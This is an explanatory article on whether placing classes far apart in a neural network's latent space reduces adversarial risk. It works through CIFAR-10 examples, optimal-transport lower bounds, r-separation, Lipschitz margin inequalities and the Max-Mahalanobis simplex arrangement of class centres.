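# Distance between classes in a network's latent space and its effect on adversarial risk

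## Latent space, decision boundaries and adversarial risk

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It converts each input into a vector of numbers, called its latent representation, and the vector's position determines the label. A small, deliberate change to the input can push the vector across the boundary between two classes and change the label, even when a person would see no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

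Since about 2018, several groups have tried to make networks less vulnerable by training them to place classes far apart in the latent space, the space that contains these vectors. They reason that an attacker should need to change the picture more if its vector has further to travel before reaching another class. But the attacker changes pixels, and a network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the vector it computes from them.

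### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, cats and trucks. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives a photograph as a list x of 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

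The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. What comes out just before the final layer is the latent representation, or the features: z = Z(x), in the notation of Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, z typically holds a few hundred numbers. The final layer then computes one score per class,

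h = Wz + b,

where W has a row of weights for each class and b a constant for each. The score of class i is Wᵢ·z + bᵢ, and the network's label is the class with the highest score.

The decision boundary between frog (class i) and cat (class j) lies where those two scores tie:

(Wᵢ − Wⱼ)·z + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0.

This is a straight line if z has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, if it has more. The distance from the frog's features to that surface is the difference between the two scores divided by the length of Wᵢ − Wⱼ. The latent margin is the smallest of these distances over the nine other classes.

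Pang and colleagues also rewrite the final layer in terms of distances. The score of class i equals minus the squared distance from z to the point ½Wᵢ, plus a constant for that class and a term that is the same for every class. If the constants are equal, the network picks the class whose point is nearest to z out of the ten, and the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their points. An ordinary classifier therefore has something like class centres, but the features need not cluster around them.

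The same boundary is not flat in pixel space, because Z is nonlinear. The input margin, the smallest change to x that changes the label, depends on how strongly Z stretches distances around that picture, so two frog pictures with equal latent margins can have very different input margins.

Training sets the weights by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the network favours the wrong class. The standard choice is softmax cross-entropy. It first converts the scores into probabilities,

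p(i) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ),

and then takes L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class. With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17 if that class is correct. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 give exactly the same loss, since only the differences between scores matter. For Pang and colleagues this is the root of the trouble: the loss puts no direct constraint on where the features lie, so long as they lie well to the correct side of each boundary.

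### Perturbations, risk and robust accuracy

An attacker who may change anything can replace the frog with a cat, so the size of the change must be limited. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change δ that the attacker may add to x. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in x. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

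Common limits on adversarial perturbations for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker shift each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. Shifting all of them by the full eight steps produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. However, the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit does not allow. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a result in one norm does not carry over to the other.

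Adversarial risk is the probability that a picture drawn at random has some allowed change that produces a wrong label. For a classifier f, with (x, y) standing for a random picture and its correct class,

R(ε) = Pr[ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y ].

At ε = 0, adversarial risk is the ordinary error rate, and it can only grow with ε. Pydi and Jog (2022) point out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that published definitions differ in what the attacker may do and in what counts as an error. The definition used here compares the network's answer with the label of the original picture. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition the risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart in the input space. If a frog picture and a cat picture are closer than that, some point lies within ε of both, and any label the network gives that point is wrong for at least one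 of them. Rearranging the latent space cannot remove this limit, because the limit depends on the distance between the pictures in the input space.

Checking every point within ε of an image in 3,072 dimensions is infeasible, so researchers search for adversarial examples with gradient-based attacks. The attack usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves the image a short step in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back within ε of the original if it has gone too far, and repeats.

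Adversarial training builds the same search into the training of the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that runs from many random starting points ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that gradient methods would rarely find a change that raises the loss much more.

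Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a given attack fails to find an adversarial example. It is an optimistic estimate of one minus the adversarial risk, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds into a fixed test called AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, where the loss gives a gradient-based attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. A reported robust accuracy therefore means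 little unless the attack is named.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. MNIST is the easier set, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in grey tones and with little variation in background (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). For CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models from a public leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best of them reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. The leaderboard's entries run only to 2024, but after seven years of work about a quarter of the test pictures were still either open to attack or misclassified without one. CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes and only 500 training pictures for each, is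 much harder, and Bunzel's 38 models for it average 32% robust accuracy at the same budget.

### Separation and density

Separation is the distance between different classes, and density is how closely the samples of one class lie together. Both terms apply to images and to their features. Pang and colleagues measure density in feature space as the number of training points per unit of volume.

Suppose z has only two entries, so each picture is a point on a plane, and there are four pictures of frogs and four of cats. In layout A, the frogs are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cats form the same cross around (6, 0). Layout B has the same centres, but each cross is two and a half times as wide. Layout C is layout A with every coordinate multiplied by ten.

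| Measure | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between class centres | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Mean distance between a frog and a cat | 6.08 | 6.52 | 60.8 |
| Distance between the nearest frog and cat | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| Mean distance from a dot to its own centre | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Dots per unit of area within a class | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

The first three rows are common measures of separation, but they give different results for B. The distance between centres does not reflect the classes' spread towards each other. The mean distance between a frog and a cat rises slightly, while the gap between the nearest pair shrinks from 4 to 1. The nearest-pair gap matters most to an attacker, since the easiest picture to attack is one that already lies near the other class. But it depends on a single pair of dots, so one mislabelled photograph can make it misleading.

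Within-class spread, in the fourth row, is the usual proxy for density, because counting points per unit of volume is impractical when z has hundreds of entries. The other distances can also be measured in multiples of this spread. For example, the centres are 6 spreads apart in A but only 2.4 in B.

*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks (2026)*, a paper on disguised prompts to language models, uses both the mean distance and the nearest distance, and describes larger distances between classes as generally good for robustness. Other researchers use the optimal transport distance (the least movement needed to turn the samples of one class into those of another) or average the distances over only the closest tenth of each class. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) describe such methods as inconsistent with one another and warn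 that they may not even correlate. Two papers can therefore both report better separation while using different measures.

### The claim under examination

Xiong and colleagues surveyed research on how the properties of data affect adversarial robustness. In May 2023 they searched leading conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security. The search returned 4,359 distinct papers. They kept 71 after reading and added six more by following references. They sorted the 77 by the property each paper studies, such as the number of training samples, the number of dimensions or the quality of the labels. They report that greater distance between classes lowers adversarial risk because it makes it harder for an attacker to construct a perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. They also report that adversarial examples tend to occur where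 samples are sparse, and that dense classes are associated with lower risk.

Most of the methods they found for increasing separation add or replace a term in the loss to push the features of different classes apart. These methods also try to avoid spreading out each class, since layout B shows how easily a wider spread can undo the benefit. More recently, Singh (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, calls the overlap of classes in feature space "a significant contributor to adversarial susceptibility" and proposes a training method that removes it.

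The agreement among the 77 papers warrants some caution. Xiong and colleagues collected the reported results without repeating the attacks, and such results often shrink when retested with AutoAttack. Most of the experiments use only images. A loss also acts only on the training images, and separating their features well does not guarantee that the features of new images will be equally far apart.

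The summary also uses one word for two different distances. Some of the papers prove results about the distance between pictures of different classes, measured in the same units as the attacker's budget. The losses act on distances between features, which have no fixed unit. Layout C is the network behind layout A with all its features multiplied by ten and the weights W divided by ten. Separation grows tenfold by all three measures, but every picture, attacked or not, keeps the same scores and label, so the adversarial risk does not change. Greater latent separation can lower the risk only if it grows faster than the network's magnification of small pixel changes.

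## Proofs about distance between classes in the data

Several proofs use the distance between classes in the input space, meaning between the pictures themselves, rather than in the latent space. They derive the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach, whatever its architecture or training.

### Two Gaussian classes

In the simplest case, each class is a round Gaussian cloud, which follows a bell curve with the same spread σ in every direction. One cloud has its centre at μ and the other at −μ, so the centres lie 2‖μ‖ apart, and both classes are equally common. The attacker may move each point by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. If ε is less than ‖μ‖, the lowest possible adversarial risk is

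R*(ε) = Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The classifier that reaches this value has a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Points of the first class lie ‖μ‖ from the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker succeeds whenever a point starts less than ε from the boundary or on the wrong side of it. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can shift every point by ε straight towards the other class. This leaves two clouds with centres only ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint, and even the best classifier for those clouds has the error rate in the formula. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved a more general version for two clouds of the same shape, which need not be round. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*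 (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave another proof for round clouds.

| ‖μ‖ | σ | Lowest error rate without an attack | Lowest adversarial risk at ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Doubling the distance between the centres cuts the risk by a factor of more than 100, and halving the spread cuts it by a factor of seven. If ε is at least ‖μ‖, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, and no classifier does better than random guessing.

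The norm of the attacker's budget also matters. Suppose the inputs have 101 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first entry has a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and the remaining 100 have means of 0.3 and −0.3. Together, the 100 weaker entries help separate the classes, and the lowest error rate without an attack is 0.016%. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can shift the means of all 100 to zero and the mean of the first from 2 to 1.7. The lowest adversarial risk is then 4.5%. The classifier that attains it uses only the first entry, so it gets 2.3% of unaltered inputs wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues derived this effect in general and concluded that accuracy and robustness can conflict when the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the data.

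Two classes with the same centre can still be partly distinguishable if their spreads differ. Pydi and Jog solved this case for one-dimensional Gaussians, where the best classifier assigns points far from the centre to the wider class. For standard deviations of 3 and 1, their formula gives a lowest possible error rate of 26% without an attack and 36% with an attack at ε = 0.5.

### Matching pictures across classes

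If a frog image and a cat image are within 2ε of each other, an attack can make any classifier get at least one of them wrong. This holds even for real images, which do not follow Gaussian distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues used this fact to calculate the lowest possible risk exactly.

Suppose a dataset contains four pictures of frogs and four of cats. Frogs 1, 2 and 3 are within 2ε of cat 1 and no other cat, and frog 4 is within 2ε of cat 2 only. Three of the four close pairs share cat 1, so at most two pairs have no picture in common. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one picture wrong in each of those two pairs, so it gets at least two of the eight pictures wrong. A classifier can achieve this minimum by getting only cats 1 and 2 wrong, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is 25%.

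For two equally common classes with distributions p₀ and p₁, the general formula is

R*(ε) = ½ [1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)].

D_ε is the smallest share of pairs that lie more than 2ε apart, over all ways of pairing the frogs with the cats. In the example it is one half. Finding D_ε is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving a frog onto a cat is 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise. Pydi and Jog later found a simpler proof of the formula.

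Under this cost, extra distance has no value once it exceeds 2ε. When every frog is more than 2ε from every cat, the lowest risk is already zero, and moving the classes further apart cannot reduce it. A large average distance does not guarantee a low risk either, because some pairs may still be close. A small average distance does guarantee a high one. Pydi and Jog proved that

R*(ε) ≥ ½ [1 − W₁/(2ε)],

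where W₁ is the average distance between partners when the pairing makes that average as small as possible. If W₁ equals ε, for instance, every classifier has a risk of at least 25%. They add that such bounds are often too loose for practical use.

In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) express the same limit as an amount of data to discard. Their separation function S(t) is the smallest share of the data whose removal leaves the two classes at least t apart. They prove that, for classes that do not overlap, the lowest adversarial risk at ε equals S(2ε). In the example, removing cats 1 and 2 is enough, so S(2ε) is again two pictures out of eight.

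### Bounds for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the optimal transport bound for two classes from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 (cats and horses) and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They took 2,000 training pictures from each class, measured the distance between every cross-class pair, marked the pairs within 2ε and used a standard matching algorithm to find the best pairing. The main results use the ℓ2 norm because the classes were so far apart in the ℓ∞ norm that the bounds were of little interest.

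They then compared the bounds with the errors of adversarially trained networks under PGD attack on the same images. The networks made more errors than the bound required, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the bound reached the level of random guessing at a far larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so by that measure its classes were the best separated.

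Pydi and Jog repeated the calculation for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the lowest possible risk stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. They did not conclude that a classifier could be this robust on all photographs of cats and dogs. A few thousand pictures leave large gaps in the input space, where new pictures may fall.

To allow for this, they replaced each picture with a Gaussian cloud around it and used the two-Gaussian formula to bound the risk for each matched pair. With a spread of half the mean distance between the classes, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 rises from zero to 25%. But for two pictures at the mean distance, that much noise would cause an error rate of 16% even without an attack. The 25% therefore reflects the choice of noise as well as the strength of the attacker, and is a poor guide to the limit for real photographs.

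*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later added bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, extended the bounds from two classes to many. With more than two classes, the lowest possible risk depends on more than which pairs of pictures the attacker can merge, or turn into the same picture. Suppose a frog, a cat and a truck are equally likely, and the attacker can merge any two of them but not all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the attacker can also merge all three, the classifier is right only a third of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore record every group of pictures that the attacker can merge and find the lowest risk by linear programming. They report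 that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with several classes than with two.

### r-separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, studied the case in which the lowest risk is zero. They called a data distribution r-separated if any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. To check whether real data come close to this, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture of another class in four datasets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection).

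| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

A classifier can be perfectly robust on the training images only if the value in the last column exceeds 1, which it does for all four datasets. The SVHN value leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

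These distances show that the classes do not touch, but they give no evidence that the classes form compact groups with wide gaps between them. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means that the closest pair of images from different classes differs by about 54 brightness steps out of 255 in at least one of 3,072 values. Two images of the same class may easily differ by as much.

For r-separated data, Yang and colleagues construct a classifier that makes no errors and withstands every change up to r. It gives each class i the score

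fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ)/r,

where dist(x, Xᵢ) is the distance from x to the nearest possible picture of class i. The label is the class with the lowest score. A frog picture has a frog score of 0, and its score for every other class is at least 2, because those classes are at least 2r away. Moving the picture by r changes its distance to any class by at most r, and so changes each score by at most 1. The frog score can rise to 1 at most and the others can fall to 1 at least, so no smaller change can alter the label.

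The scores also change smoothly. Their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, is at most 1/r. With the distance measured in CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 could then change each score by at most 0.29, and the correct class would still lead by at least 1.4.

The construction requires knowing the distance to every possible frog picture, including those nobody has taken. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the closest training picture. The test-to-training distances in the table do not show that this works. A test frog could lie 0.22 from the nearest training cat and 0.3 from the nearest training frog, and the classifier would label it a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to whole distributions, while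 their measurements cover only samples. They argue that cross-class pairs close enough to be a problem must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, and they report proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

Yang and colleagues argue against the view that robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues had described a distribution for which this is true, and the example above with 101 entries is similar. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in Tsipras's distribution overlap, and that the result requires a budget as large as the distance between the class means, which is far above the usual budgets for images. Both results are correct, but they describe different data. If photographs are r-separated, the loss of accuracy in robust networks must come from the training method, the network or a shortage of data.

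### How many samples a robust classifier needs

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, networks fell furthest short on new pictures. An adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of CIFAR-10's training pictures but only 44% of its test pictures. With TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for a picture and for an altered copy, robust accuracy was 48.6%. It rose to 52.3% when they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Methods have since improved, and Bunzel gives a leaderboard figure of 75% under the stronger AutoAttack. For cats and dogs, though, the optimal transport bound permits perfect robustness on the sampled pictures at the same budget. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses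 the amount of training data.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, showed how the amount of training data needed depends on the distance between classes. They considered two classes that a flat boundary can separate, leaving room for an attack of size r on either side. The inputs have d entries, and the learner sees n training examples. Earlier work, including Schmidt and colleagues', had mostly covered classes that overlap or lie close together.

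If the room is exactly r, only one flat boundary may be perfectly robust. Finding it requires training examples from the edges of both classes, and the number required grows with the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for every learning method there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected adversarial risk is at least a constant times d/n. Ordinary accuracy is much easier, because any boundary that separates the classes is enough. For the same distributions, the method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an expected error rate of at most a constant times 1/n.

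The gap closes when the classes lie further apart. If the margin is r + γ, the adversarial risk can fall to a constant times Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend on the dimension, and doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A simple algorithm achieves it. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and takes the training examples one by one, moving each by up to r in the direction most likely to cause an error. If the current weights misclassify the moved example, the algorithm adds it to the weights, or subtracts it if it belongs to the negative class.

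Distance beyond 2ε can therefore make a robust classifier easier to learn, although it cannot lower the risk of the best possible classifier, which is already zero. The proof covers only flat boundaries in the input space, and no flat boundary separates CIFAR-10's frogs from its cats nearly this reliably.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also extended the upper bound to kernel classifiers, which draw a flat boundary in a feature space defined by a fixed formula. The relevant margin is then measured in feature space after the attack has moved the features, an effect that a simple distance between class centres ignores. This comes closer to the claim about latent separation. But a neural network learns its features from the same limited data, and the theorem does not cover that step.

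### From existence to training

Głuch and Urbanke tried to turn an accurate classifier into a robust one. Their method cuts the input space into random cells and gives each cell the label that the original classifier assigns most often to the data inside it. If the cells are smaller than the gap between the classes, no cell contains data from both classes. An attack that can move a picture by at most ε then fails on any picture that lies more than ε from the walls of its cell.

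In high dimensions, however, most of a small cell lies close to a wall. To keep the share of exposed pictures around α, the method requires classes to be about dε/α apart. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and α = 0.1, that distance is roughly 15,000, ignoring constant factors, but no two CIFAR-10 pictures can be more than about 55 apart. If the pictures occupy a region of much lower dimension, that dimension replaces d and the required distance is smaller.

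Another obstacle is the size of the network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) replied to Yang and colleagues in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They proved that, for N training pictures from two well-separated classes, a network with about Nd weights, apart from logarithmic factors, can be perfectly robust on the training set. For all of CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million, which is large but feasible. But robustness on new pictures can require a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes and ordinary accuracy is therefore easy. The flat boundary passes too close to some pictures, and a boundary that stays far enough from every picture may have to bend in more places than a network of moderate size can represent.

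The lower bound is a worst-case result, meaning that some separated classes require such a network, but photographs may not be among them. If photographs occupy a region of dimension k, the necessary size grows exponentially with k instead, and nobody knows k precisely for photographs. Li and colleagues conjecture that network size explains the drop in robust accuracy on test pictures. The steady improvement on CIFAR-10 since 2017 suggests that training methods and data have also limited robust accuracy.

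Even when a small robust network exists, gradient descent may not find it. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves this for two-layer networks trained on nearly orthogonal examples. If training drives the loss to zero, a very small change to the input can flip the resulting network's label for every training example. The result holds for any network width and any starting weights.

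*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies data in k well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Some two-layer networks classify new examples correctly and withstand input changes of order √d, which is as much as the distance between clusters allows. When k is large, gradient training produces networks that are just as accurate on new examples but much less robust.

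*Feature Averaging* (2024) puts the loss of robustness in a similar setting at a factor of about √k for k clusters, or roughly ten for 100 clusters. In the robust network, each hidden unit responds to only one cluster. Gradient descent does not learn this arrangement from the class labels. These three results concern two-layer networks and ordinary training, so adversarial training or a different loss might still reach the robust solution.

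## Proofs and certificates linking latent distance to input distance

The network's Lipschitz constant connects latent distance to input distance, because it limits how far a change in the pixels can move the features.

### The margin inequality

Let K be the Lipschitz constant of Z, the part of the network that computes the features. For any picture x and any change δ,

‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖.

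If a frog picture has a latent margin of m, the attacker must move its features at least that far to change the label. A change of length ‖δ‖ moves them by at most K‖δ‖, so it cannot succeed unless K‖δ‖ is at least m. Therefore

input margin ≥ m/K.

If the latent margin is 6 and K is 12, for example, no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 can alter the label.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give this inequality and a second version for the whole network. If K_F is the Lipschitz constant from pixels to scores, then

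input margin ≥ (top score − next score) / (√2 K_F).

The √2 appears because two scores can move at once. A change of length ‖δ‖ moves the vector of scores by at most K_F‖δ‖. The attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score and raising the next one equally, each by K_F‖δ‖/√2.

Both versions give a lower bound on the input margin, so a small value of m/K does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby. K is the largest stretch anywhere in the input space, and the network may stretch distances much less near a particular picture. The bound also concerns only whether the label changes, so a picture that the network labels wrongly can have a large input margin.

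*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture to show that a large margin does not ensure robustness when the constant is unknown. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the top score led by 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.07 erased the lead. A network built so that K_F is at most 1 guaranteed its label against changes up to a length of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34. The ResNet's lead was 30 times as large, but its K_F must be at least 103 for such a small change to erase it.

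### Multiplying the features by ten

The inequality also explains why layout C had the same adversarial risk as layout A despite having ten times the separation. Multiplying the features by ten also multiplies their Lipschitz constant by ten. With class centres 6 apart, a picture halfway between its class centre and the edge of its region, and K = 12, the quantities change as follows.

| Quantity | Original network | Rescaled network |
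| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between class centres | 6 | 60 |
| Latent margin of the picture | 1.5 | 15 |
| Lipschitz constant of the features | 12 | 120 |
| Guaranteed input margin | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Label of every picture, attacked or not | same | same |

Dividing all latent distances by the within-class spread removes the effect of overall scale, but the resulting distances still don't measure robustness. The spread measures how much the features vary between natural pictures of one class. An attacker can look for a direction in pixel space that natural pictures rarely vary along and that the network stretches far more than the directions they usually vary along. Comparing the robustness of two networks therefore requires knowing how far an attack can move their features, as well as how far apart the classes are.

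### Gaussian classes and the simplex arrangement

In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) worked out where class centres should go in the latent space. They assumed that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary between two equally common classes is again halfway between their centres.

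Their Theorem 2 gives the average distance d from a sample to the boundary between its class and another class. If the two centres are Δ apart,

E[d] = √(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)].

The formula follows because a sample's position along the line between the centres, measured from the boundary, is a normal variable with mean Δ/2 and standard deviation 1, and d is its absolute value. The derivative of E[d] with respect to Δ is ½[1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)], which is never negative, so the average distance to the boundary increases with the distance between centres.

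| Distance between centres (Δ) | Average distance to the boundary | Share of samples on the wrong side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.00003% |

This measure is flawed because the theorem's average includes the distances of misclassified samples. In the first row, two identical clouds have an average distance of 0.80 even though half the samples get the wrong label. The flaw matters little once Δ exceeds about 4, where the average is close to Δ/2.

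Theorem 3 concerns more than two classes. Pang and colleagues measure the robustness of the whole classifier by half the distance between its two closest centres. They require the centres to average to zero and fix the length s of the longest one, since otherwise the distances could grow without limit. For c classes, they prove that

½ · (smallest distance between centres) ≤ s · √(c / (2(c − 1))).

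The proof uses the fact that the smallest squared distance between two centres cannot exceed the average over all pairs. For centres that sum to zero, this average equals 2/(c − 1) times the sum of their squared lengths, so it is at most 2cs²/(c − 1). Taking the square root and halving it gives the bound. The bound is reached only if every centre has length s and all pairs are equally far apart, which is the simplex arrangement.

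For three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each multiplied by s. For four, they form a regular tetrahedron. Pang and colleagues give a short algorithm that places the centres one at a time, each at the required angle to all the earlier ones. The arrangement needs at least c − 1 dimensions, so nine are enough for CIFAR-10's ten classes.

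With ten classes and s = 10, the value Pang and colleagues used, the centres lie 14.9 apart. A feature vector exactly at its centre is 7.45 from each of the nine boundaries around it. Ten centres of the same length at right angles to one another would give 7.07, so the simplex arrangement adds only 5%, and for 100 classes it adds 0.5%. The length s matters much more, because doubling it doubles every distance, but rescaling can also do this without any benefit.

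Samples scatter around their class centre, and an attacker can choose the nearest boundary. If the features are Gaussian with a spread of 1, the average distance to the nearest of the nine boundaries is about 6.4. This is lower than 7.45 because Pang and colleagues average the distance for each pair of classes separately.

### From 7.45 to a change in pixels

The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. A photograph whose features lie at the class centre is therefore guaranteed safe if K is below 7.45/1.74, or about 4.3. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the limit on K rises to 14.9.

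Neither theorem limits K. Pang and colleagues write that the best robustness in the latent space "further results in better robustness in the input space", but they do not prove this step. They expect that training can produce the desired features because neural networks can approximate very general functions. Those functions include very steep ones, so this argument gives no upper bound on K.

Their choice of s does not supply one either, because they tried several values and chose the one with the lowest error on unaltered validation images. They also note that when s is too large, the network's weights tend to grow sharply during training. Larger weights allow a larger Lipschitz constant, so the network may place the centres further apart just by stretching all distances.

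The distance between pictures also limits how small K can be. If a network with a K of 4.3 maps a frog and a cat exactly to their class centres, which are 14.9 apart, the two pictures must be at least 3.5 apart in pixel space, twice the attacker's limit of 1.74. The 2ε condition from the proofs about input distance therefore still applies, however the network arranges its features.

### The region an attack can reach

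Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the attack in the latent space. For each image, they define the adversarial polytope as the set of all feature vectors that the attacker can produce within the budget. They enclose it in a convex region and write λ for the largest distance from the centre of the polytope to the edge of that region. By their Proposition 2, a margin of more than 2λ between the two closest samples of different classes gives a decision boundary with guaranteed robustness.

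If λ is the largest such distance for any sample and each polytope is centred on the unaltered features, the attacker can move each sample's features by at most λ. If the features of a frog and a cat start more than 2λ apart, their reachable regions cannot overlap, so a boundary can pass between them. A classifier that gives each feature vector the label of the nearest known sample would have such a boundary.

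However, Mustafa and colleagues classify by the nearest class centre, and the condition is not enough for that rule. Suppose the features are single numbers, with the frog centre at 0, the cat centre at 10 and the boundary at 5. The frog closest to the cats is at 4.5, the cat closest to the frogs is at 8, and λ is 1. These two samples are 3.5 apart, more than 2λ, but the attacker can move the frog to 5.5, where the classifier labels it a cat. The rule is safe only if each sample's distance to the boundary exceeds λ. The proposition also covers only the samples whose distances it compares, so it gives no guarantee for new pictures.

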